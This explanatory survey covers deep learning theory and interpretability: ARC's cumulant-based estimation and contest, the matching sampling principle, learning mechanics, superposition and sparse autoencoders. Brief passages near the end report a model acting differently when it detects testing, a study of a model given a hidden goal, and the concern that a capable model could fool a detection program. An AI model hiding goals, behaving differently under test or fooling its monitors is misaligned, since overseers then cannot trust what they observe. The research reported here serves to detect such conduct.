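The survey also reports that one contestant used infinite-width theory, which describes an infinitely wide 32-layer ReLU network as a Gaussian process, to prove a limit on sampling. No other fixed set of the same number of points, with positive weights on the points, could reduce the theory's measure of error by more than about 0.02%. Better sampling would therefore have to adapt to the particular network, use negative weights or need less computation per run.

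*Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), by another contestant, investigates why cumulant methods lost. Pepper's sampling-free estimator had about four times the squared error of evenly spread sampling that used the same amount of computation. Carrying the full table of third cumulants through 32 layers would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the whole compute budget, and a substitute that needed less computation became inaccurate in the deep layers. When Pepper supplied the true skewness and kurtosis of every neuron, the squared error fell by a factor of 500. Even in the last layer, the median excess kurtosis was only 0.37, which changes a ReLU's average output by about 1.5% if its input has mean 0. The correction formula was therefore adequate at this depth, and the difficulty was in estimating the skewness and kurtosis it requires.

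For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo, ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard, reported beating pure sampling by a factor of about 200. The contest's score multiplies the squared error by the share of the budget used, counting any share below a tenth as a tenth. The standard third-cumulant algorithm would have used 3.7 times the budget, and 504aldo cut this to a quarter of the budget, partly by compressing the contributions of earlier layers.

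| Width | Layers | L/n | Cumulant methods compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 0.008 | about 1,000 times better |
| 256 | 4 | 0.016 | 10 to 100 times better |
| 256 | 8 | 0.031 | better at low orders, worse with fourth cumulants |
| 256 | 32 | 0.125 | about 8 times worse |
| 1,024 | 16 | 0.016 | about 200 times better |

These rows use different measures, but the pattern fits the conjecture about depth and width. The first-phase networks had a ratio eight times that of the second-phase networks. For K = 3, this would raise the squared error by a factor of 8³ = 512.

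The contestants' figures come from the public leaderboard or their own tests. AIcrowd bases the final ranking on a new run with unseen networks, and it had not finished this re-evaluation for the first phase when it described the best methods. The organisers and contestants report that the same kind of method led, but the exact margins are provisional.

### Why trained networks are harder

All these results are for random weights. Training can produce neurons for which the first correction is much worse than no correction.

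Suppose a neuron's sum has mean 0 and variance 1. With the first correction, the estimated average of its ReLU output is

0.399 × (1 − κ/24).

For κ = 0.1, the correction lowers the estimate by only 0.4%. Now suppose that the neuron responds to one rare property of the input, so that its sum is 10 with probability 0.005, −10 with probability 0.005, and 0 otherwise. The mean is still 0, and the variance is 0.01 × 10² = 1, as before. But the average fourth power is 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100, which makes κ = 100 − 3 = 97. The formula gives

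0.399 × (1 − 97/24) = −1.21,

which is impossible, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The true average is 0.005 × 10 = 0.05.

Without the correction, the estimate is 0.399, which is eight times too large. Adding more corrections makes the estimate worse, with running totals of 0.399, −1.21, 12.97 and −96.96. This is strong coupling, and widening the network would not help if the neuron still followed this one signal.

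In a layer with random weights, each neuron mixes many signals, which helps keep the approximation accurate. If a neuron adds up m independent signals of this kind with equal weights, κ falls to 97/m, so 970 signals would bring it down to 0.1. Training can undo the mixing by giving one signal a large weight. Trained networks probably have many rare signals, since under the superposition hypothesis they store many features that are seldom active together.

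Anyone who knows that the sparse signal is 0 except on one input in a hundred, when it is 10 or −10 equally often, can compute the exact average with one multiplication. The distribution is simple, but its cumulants summarize it badly. For trained networks, ARC plans to give the estimating algorithm extra information of this sort, which tells it what to track. ARC calls this information advice or an explanation.

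### The matching sampling principle

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the goal as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. For any type of network there should be an estimating algorithm, and for any setting of the weights there should be an explanation that is not much longer than the list of weights. Given both the weights and the explanation, the algorithm should:

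1. take no longer than running the network on N random inputs, up to a constant factor;
2. have a squared error no larger than that of averaging the N outputs;
3. be mechanistic, which means that it derives the estimate from the network's structure and does not generalise from sample outputs.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose an algorithm has an uninformative explanation of a network with n input bits, and evaluates the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, getting 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic algorithm whose only other evidence pointed to an average of 0 should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no information about the network's structure that connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

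An explanation could satisfy the first two conditions even if it consisted only of the average output. To rule this out, ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

Sampling works without any understanding of a network, so the conjecture may seem too optimistic. ARC argues for it on the grounds that if an average differs from a simple estimate by more than chance could produce, something in the structure must be responsible. Its example is a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple estimate is that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and detecting the difference takes about 10,000 samples. If the output depends on only the first 10 bits, an explanation that points this out lets the algorithm check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer. The explanation doesn't need to account for the figure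 of 49%, which may be an accident of the 1,024 output values.

The principle requires a method only to match sampling because some networks may have no structure to exploit. If there were time to check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations, the best method would do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an algorithm that matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on trained networks, which have more structure. For instance, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

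That example assumes that the conditions are already known to be independent. In a real network, finding this out would be the hard part, and the conjecture is only that an explanation exists. ARC also proposes a stronger version, in which a second algorithm follows the training run and builds the explanation as it goes, taking no longer than training itself. This would about double the total computation. Wu and colleagues suggest that such an explanation could separate the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. The explanation would start from their work on random networks and be updated at each training step.

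Nobody has proved the principle, and Wu and colleagues call a related conjecture bold. It would imply that researchers can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without playing any games between them.

Progress so far is mainly on random problems, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believes have no structure to point out and so need no explanation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for estimating quantities such as the number of solutions to a random logic formula. The methods alternate between one exact step of the calculation and a simplification that keeps the intermediate result small. The simplification discards the information expected to matter least for the remaining steps, much as renormalisation discards fine detail. Apart from slowly growing factors, the methods match or beat sampling on all but one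 of the problems.

### Small trained networks that resist

The closest this work has come to trained networks is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because training can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. ARC instead writes the final neuron's sum as a polynomial in the inputs and uses the coefficients, which determine all the cumulants, as the explanation. For example, if the sum is x² − 1, with x a standard normal input, its variance is 2, its third cumulant is 8 and its fourth is 48.

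For larger polynomials, each cumulant is a sum over many ways of combining the coefficients. In 2025, ARC could compute this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input, and was still looking for a faster method for other cases. It also believed an algorithm could learn the coefficients during training. Even a complete solution would leave the first layer random, so that layer would not have learned new features.

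The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how difficult fully trained networks are to analyse. It is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The best-studied models are recurrent networks trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They take in the sequence one number at a time and update a small set of neurons at each step.

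The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and handles sequences of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear. In each region, the difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive a₀ and a₁. In four regions, the relative size of a₀ and a₁ guarantees the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,000, so the network can be wrong only if x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. Calculating the size of this small set of inputs predicts the error rate correctly in a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

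A model with 32 parameters is 98.5% accurate on sequences of three numbers. By exploiting approximate symmetries, the researchers estimated its accuracy about as efficiently as sampling does. The next model they studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and is 95.3% accurate on sequences of ten numbers. They found one neuron that stores the largest number up to the previous step, and others that store the largest number with one position left out. This helped them build a 22-neuron network by hand that reached 99% accuracy. But they could explain only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the others had dense connections, and the approximation errors grew for more complicated neurons.

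The researchers therefore had a partial, understandable account of the model, but no good estimate of its accuracy. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this model, although GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters.

### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for. It says an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, as long as an algorithm can use it to make estimates. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability.

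One can reasonably argue that the result is an explanation. Cumulant propagation follows the distribution of signals through the actual weights of one network, so it comes closer than a theory of an ensemble to the step-by-step causal account that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. It predicts things that were not used to build it, such as the probability of an event that has never occurred. Because the estimate is differentiable, it also predicts how a small change to any weight would affect the average output.

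A long enough "explanation" of a network can simply restate the network or list everything it does. ARC addresses this with surprise accounting, a standard that does not depend on human readers. It counts, in bits, how much an explanation relies on checks whose results it gives no reason to expect, then adds whatever remains surprising about the network's performance. For the 10-parameter model, ARC counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, so ARC considers the model fully understood. Checking every linear region of a deep network would use far more bits than the weights contain, so ARC would not count it as understanding even if it gave the exact accuracy.

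Still, an estimation algorithm estimates only the quantity its users specify, whereas a person who understood a circuit might notice a danger that nobody had thought to define. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, developers need a formula or program that detects one, and ARC acknowledges that a more capable model could fool such a program. They also need a description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues' method assumes Gaussian inputs, and extending it to inputs known only through examples, such as ordinary text, is an open problem.

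The explanation may also contain claims that the algorithm cannot check. For example, training might try many random networks and keep the one with the most unusual average output. According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the explanation could then include the claim that the network is unusual by chance without supporting it, because no short argument would demonstrate it. ARC accepts this, since a procedure that builds explanations during training could still guarantee accuracy on average. That guarantee gives someone deciding whether to trust a particular network less assurance than an argument they can verify.

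The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants people to understand the estimating algorithm itself. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer prizes for the contest method that most improves understanding, and say ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. One of the contest's more useful discoveries is a borderline case by this standard. 504aldo, whose code was entirely written by Anthropic's model Claude, found that most of the computationally demanding fourth-cumulant calculation could be replaced by multiplying the covariances by a single fitted number for each layer. This halved the squared error with almost no added computation, and why it works is an open question.

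## What these theories and mechanistic interpretability can each explain

In April 2026, Simon and 13 other theorists argued that the scattered calculations about trained networks are becoming a single science, which they call learning mechanics. The group included Jacot, who helped discover the neural tangent kernel, Bordelon, who helped derive the equations for changing features, and Karkada, who calculated word vectors from word counts. The name compares training to physical mechanics, because the gradient moves a network through the space of possible weights much as a force moves an object through space.

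Proponents of an analytic theory of neural networks want it to start from the training procedure, make numerical predictions that experiments can check, and be explicit about where it breaks down. The theory would predict coarse averages, such as the loss at each stage of training, and leave out most of what individual neurons do, because a complete description would be as complex as the network itself.

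Part of their evidence is that very different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures, for example, produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If many networks share a behaviour, something they have in common probably causes it, and a simple theory may be able to describe that cause. The evidence that networks also share internal representations is weaker, because the result depends on how researchers measure similarity.

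Some of the laws still have no derivation. Scaling laws, for example, describe how a large model's loss falls as a power of its size, data and computation, but developers find the exponents by experiment. No theory can yet predict the exponents reliably in realistic settings, and Simon and colleagues regard predicting them as a decisive test of any explanation of scaling laws. Atanasov, another of the 14, points out in Europa Press' *Investigadores de Harvard tratan de desentrañar la caja negra de las IA* (2026) that Newton's law of gravity came after the discovery of a scaling law linking the planets' orbital periods and radii.

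### Physics, biology and a sceptical review

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology, with the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals corresponding to psychology. In their view, interpretability researchers still rely more on human judgement than on mathematical laws, which is natural because meaning is hard to describe mathematically. For instance, nobody can write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values, which is why engineers turned to deep learning. Learning mechanics would provide mathematical laws, but it would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

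*Quick Paper Review*, which the forum user LawrenceC posted soon after the paper appeared, argues that the paper makes a better case for the existence of some theory than for its usefulness or breadth. LawrenceC thinks the field has mainly re-derived facts that experimenters already knew. The notable exception is hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning a small model and reusing its settings on a large one, but engineers can also find the rules for this by experiment or with toy models. Deep learning engineers told LawrenceC that this kind of academic theory had not been useful for large language models.

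Much of this criticism seems fair. Deriving the μP scalings takes about a page of counting, and theorists had the wrong learning rate for ordinary language models until they used the right loss function. Researchers also knew that language models arrange the months in a circle before anyone derived this. But theorists then discovered that the circle survives in word vectors even without any information about which months occur together.

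LawrenceC also objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and so cannot provide a rigorous tool for auditing that network. This is true of the programme as Simon and colleagues describe it. Some related methods start from a single network's weights. Susceptibilities can locate attention heads, and the Alignment Research Center's methods produce estimates that perhaps only an algorithm can read. Neither approach has yet recovered the full algorithm of a large model.

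A few days later, LawrenceC published a follow-up, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*. A summary on the news aggregator Pulse Augur mentions mean-field theories, which allow features to change, and their recent extension to deeper networks.

### Whether the missing theory is about data

One commenter on the review drew a different conclusion from the same record. The commenter argued that deep learning theory has become fairly impressive but has had great trouble connecting to the most advanced language models. On this view, if the theory were worse, nobody could tell whether the complexity it misses was in the learning process or in the data. Because the theory is good, its trouble with these models suggests that the complexity is in the data.

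The commenter compared this to the physics of materials. Nearly any substance can behave like a gas, whatever its molecules are like, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the particular specimen. The intelligence of language models may be more like breaking stress. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is not clear how anyone could work that out from the loss functions of the three tasks alone.

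LawrenceC replied that theory was already sophisticated in 2016 and had already failed. An experiment that year showed that networks can fit random labels, from which no learner can generalise, so a theory of generalisation had to refer to what the network is learning. LawrenceC also asked why a theory of data would be any more useful. The no-free-lunch theorems, which the commenter had cited, imply that a learner can generalise only if it suits its data, so the learner matters as much as the data.

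Experiments show that some properties of trained networks come from the learner and others from the data. The network that Vyas and colleagues trained made better use of additional data than its infinite-width kernel did, and because both learned from the same photographs, the difference came from the learner. The shape of the circle of months, by contrast, comes from word counts.

Simon and colleagues think both theories are necessary. They want to identify the smallest set of statistics that determines what a model learns from its data. For the simplified word-vector model, this set is a table of how often words occur together. For kernel regression, it is approximately the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's mixture of modes. Nobody knows what the set is for a language model that uses context.

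### Programming languages and programs

A 2022 online discussion of Roberts and Yaida's book divided the goal of turning a network into readable code into two tasks. The first is to find the "programming language" that an architecture and its learning algorithm use, and the second is to find the "program" that a particular training run produces in that language. Most interpretability research concerns the program, whereas Roberts and Yaida's formula concerns the language, because it holds for a whole class of networks and does not specify a dataset.

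Lazy and rich training also differ in the programs a network can learn. In the lazy limit, it can learn only weighted sums of the random features it started with. The clock arithmetic that Nanda and colleagues found in a small transformer and the circuit that a language model uses to match brackets are also programs.

The division between theorists studying languages and interpretability researchers studying programs is not strict. Interpretability research produced one of the clearest facts about the language of transformers by identifying a program that an ordinary one-layer transformer cannot implement. As Barez and colleagues recount, induction heads normally need two layers, because they use records that a head in an earlier layer makes. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues built the record-keeping step into the attention calculation itself. One-layer models then learned to use their context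 in a way that they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training.

Theorists have predicted small pieces of a model's program before looking inside the model. For example, they predicted that Gemma stores the months in a ring, but they did not predict what it does with them.

A finding about a language applies to every network that uses it, but a finding about a program may apply to only some of them. According to Barez and colleagues, there is good evidence that separately trained models implement similar algorithms, but the evidence that their internal representations are also similar is fragile. If only the algorithms are similar, even a complete explanation of one model may not apply to another.

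### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers rely on four working assumptions that Simon and colleagues want theorists to make precise and, where necessary, challenge. One is that a feature is a direction in a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons, the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents French text, and a sentence produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). The feature's strength is then 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, and adding this direction to the activations should make the model's output more French.

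The word-vector theory derives directions like this, including those behind the king–queen analogy, from word counts. It also qualifies the assumption. In the example with four seasons, winter and summer are at opposite corners of a square, so strengthening one weakens the other, and adding the two gives zero. The theory's features are two waves, and each season is a combination of them, so the seasons are not separate features with independent strengths. Barez and colleagues likewise regard the assumption as a useful approximation for some concepts, not a universal law.

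A derivation also exists for a network with an activation function. Mainali (2026), in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*, explains a model by Rubin and collaborators in which the target depends on only one direction in the input. The model has two trainable layers and uses the Bayesian approach. The hidden neurons' weights point in all directions equally until a sharp transition, when groups of neurons appear whose weights line up with the direction that determines the target.

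The direction in this model is in the input, and the hidden activations don't have to follow a straight line. For example, if two ReLU neurons have weights of +1 and −1 along the useful direction, an input of 2 gives the activations (2, 0) and an input of −2 gives (0, 2). As the input goes from 2 to −2, the activations move along one axis to (0, 0) and then along the other. Subtracting the second activation from the first still recovers the input, so a linear readout can work even when the activations don't lie on a line.

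### Computations in particular places

Another assumption is that a computation takes place in a few identifiable parts of the network, but theories of very wide networks suggest that it is spread across many neurons. If a network's output is the average of similar contributions from 1,000 neurons, removing one neuron changes the output by about 0.1%, and a random half of the neurons would give nearly the same average.

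In the model by Rubin and collaborators, the neurons that line up with the useful direction form a distinct population, so removing all of them would matter even if removing any one would not. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in their transformer, where most neurons each worked on a single frequency. Attention heads are also too few for their individual effects to average out. The small transformer that Baker and colleagues studied had eight heads per layer, and its five induction heads stood out from the rest.

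Even when a computation is localized in a network, theories of the ensemble don't predict where it will be, as the copies of Pythia-14M showed. Researchers have to find it in each particular model by looking for the heads that perform it or measuring the model's susceptibilities.

How a model is trained also affects how separate its parts are. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bruijns and colleagues that introduced one task before another during pretraining. The model formed separable circuits for the two tasks, and later training to refuse certain requests had more precisely targeted effects. Developers can also choose where a model learns a concept by letting examples of it update only some of the weights, a method called gradient routing. Simon and colleagues want theorists to work out, among other things, when computations separate without such measures.

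### Sparse features and a toy model of superposition

Researchers also assume that features are sparse, meaning that each one is active on only a small fraction of inputs. Elhage and colleagues made this assumption in the best-known simple model in interpretability, which they used in 2022 to study when a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Each input to their model is a list x of feature strengths. A feature is usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to restore it:

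x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here b is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, and errors on more important features count for more.

We can work out the smallest case by hand. It has two equally important features, each active with probability p, and a single hidden number. One solution stores the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second. The expected error is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4.

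In the other solution, the features share the hidden number with opposite signs, so h = x₁ − x₂. If the first feature has a strength of 0.8 and the second is inactive, h is 0.8. The two outputs before ReLU are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so the network restores both features exactly. It makes mistakes only when both features are active, and its expected error is p²/3.

| Probability that a feature is active | Error if one feature is stored | Error if both features share |
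|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is the better of these two solutions whenever p is below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues called this sharing superposition, and found the same pattern in larger models. In one experiment with five features and two hidden numbers, the trained network stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

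Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. But such neurons can have other causes. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues that found them in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

The toy model also assumes sparse features without explaining where they come from. Simon and colleagues leave open whether training produces them because it favours simple functions. The features in the word-vector theory are not sparse. The one that separates winter words from summer words has a value for every word in that example's vocabulary. The same word vectors could be described with sparse features, such as one for winter and one for summer, and the theory does not show which description the rest of a language model uses.

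### How sparse autoencoders have fared

If features overlap, researchers can try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each activation from a few dictionary directions. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths assigned to those directions.

In the two-feature example, the dictionary needs the directions +1 and −1. The autoencoder then assigns the feature strengths (0.8, 0) to a hidden number of 0.8 and (0, 0.5) to −0.5, so it recovers two features from one number. If the features are active together at 0.8 and 0.5, the hidden number is 0.3 and the autoencoder finds only the first feature, at 0.3. The method therefore depends on the features rarely being active together.

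Neuroscientists were already using sparse dictionaries on natural images in the 1990s, and the toy models of superposition gave researchers a reason to try them on language models. By 2024 researchers had extracted millions of features from large models. In the exchange with the commenter, LawrenceC said that the toy models had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them in production.

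Barez and colleagues' survey describes several problems with sparse autoencoders. In poorly tuned ones, 10% to 50% of the features in the dictionary are almost never active. The sparsity penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ = 0.1, a feature whose true strength is 0.8 gets the lowest loss at 0.75. Newer designs avoid this underestimate, but better reconstruction and sparsity scores do not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

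Feature absorption is a more serious problem. In the survey's example, a feature that should activate on every word starting with S does not activate on "short", because a feature for that word activates instead. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. Using a dictionary entry for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry halfway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the merged entry, and a detector based on the S feature will miss the word.

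When researchers retrain an autoencoder from another random seed, often fewer than half of its features recur. The older mathematics of sparse dictionaries helps explain this, because it guarantees a unique decomposition only when the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular, and in a language model they probably are not. In 2026, Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a language model together with its autoencoder while pushing the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular, so that each activation had only one decomposition. This fix follows from the theory, but it changes the model instead of explaining the original one.

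Autoencoders can also find interpretable features in networks without superposition, so their successes are weak evidence for the toy model. They are still useful in practice. Rathi and Radford (2026) used them to help label individual words in training data that would teach a model an unwanted capability. Removing those words damaged the model's other abilities less than removing whole documents did.

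### Computations built from simpler parts

The fourth assumption is that networks build complicated computations from simpler ones, as an image classifier might combine edges into shapes and shapes into animals. Theory is least useful here. In Roberts and Yaida's corrected formula, a network is a regression on about as many features as it has weights, and no feature is built from the others. The mean-field equations track similarities from layer to layer but don't identify the parts that each layer combines.

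The first open problem that Simon and colleagues list is finding simple models of deep, nonlinear learning. Deep linear networks have complicated training but can only compute linear functions, while kernel methods can learn nonlinear functions but train in a simple way. The few models that combine nonlinear functions with complicated training are separate cases, such as the networks that learn modular addition. The theory of attention by Lavie and colleagues predicts when a head will learn to copy the previous symbol, which is half of the induction mechanism, but they did not study how a second head learns to use the copied symbol.

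The model that Mainali explains contains a modest form of composition. Its target has an easy linear component and a harder cubic component along the same direction, and the network can use what it learns from the first to learn the second. This could greatly reduce how much it has to learn. A general cubic function of 100 inputs has 171,700 third-degree coefficients, but once the network has learned the direction from the linear component, it has only one cubic coefficient left to learn.

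This reuse depends on the target, because a linear component along a different direction would not help. A theory of composition must therefore also explain which structures in natural data share parts. Researchers study this with artificial hierarchical data, and in some cases one model of such data can describe both images and text.

### Full reverse-engineering or targeted use

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they need to understand. Barez and colleagues call the two main positions ambitious and pragmatic. Ambitious researchers want a complete account of a model's algorithms, because a partial one cannot rule out a hidden failure. Pragmatic researchers want tools that help make future systems safer, and they will use methods that ignore the model's internals if those work better.

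Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an example of the pragmatic approach. The model behaved differently when its input contained signs that it was being tested. Researchers used a direction in its activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, which showed them more clearly how it behaves outside tests. They did not need to know how the model recognises a test. In another project, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it, which let them compare the teams' methods.

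Neither group can yet do what the ambitious researchers want. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, observe that most current research covers only fragments of reverse-engineering, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit. Even a careful explanation of a tiny network can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe this happening twice with networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. One team explained the learned algorithm with representation theory, a branch of algebra. A second team called that explanation incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a broader framework that covers them.

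Interpreting large models also takes a lot of compute. Researchers trace circuits through many layers with cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders, and training these for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. Researchers usually examine only part of a model's computation, so a search that finds no circuit for deception doesn't rule one out in the rest.

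The pragmatic methods also have weaknesses. A direction that steers a model correctly on one dataset may fail on another without warning. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how the model would behave in altered situations. These agents did no better than agents that saw only transcripts. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

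A mathematical theory could be most useful for a problem that affects both approaches. Researchers often study an interpretable substitute, such as a set of transcoders, in place of the original network, but a substitute can give the same outputs by a different method. On a 12-hour clock, a program that rotates angles and a program that looks up answers in a table of 144 sums agree on every input, so nobody can tell from a network's outputs which method it uses. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for a theorem that limits how much a substitute's internal computations can differ from the original's when it reconstructs the original to a given accuracy. Greenspan and colleagues hope that renormalisation could supply related guarantees about discarded detail, but nobody has yet proved them for a realistic language model.
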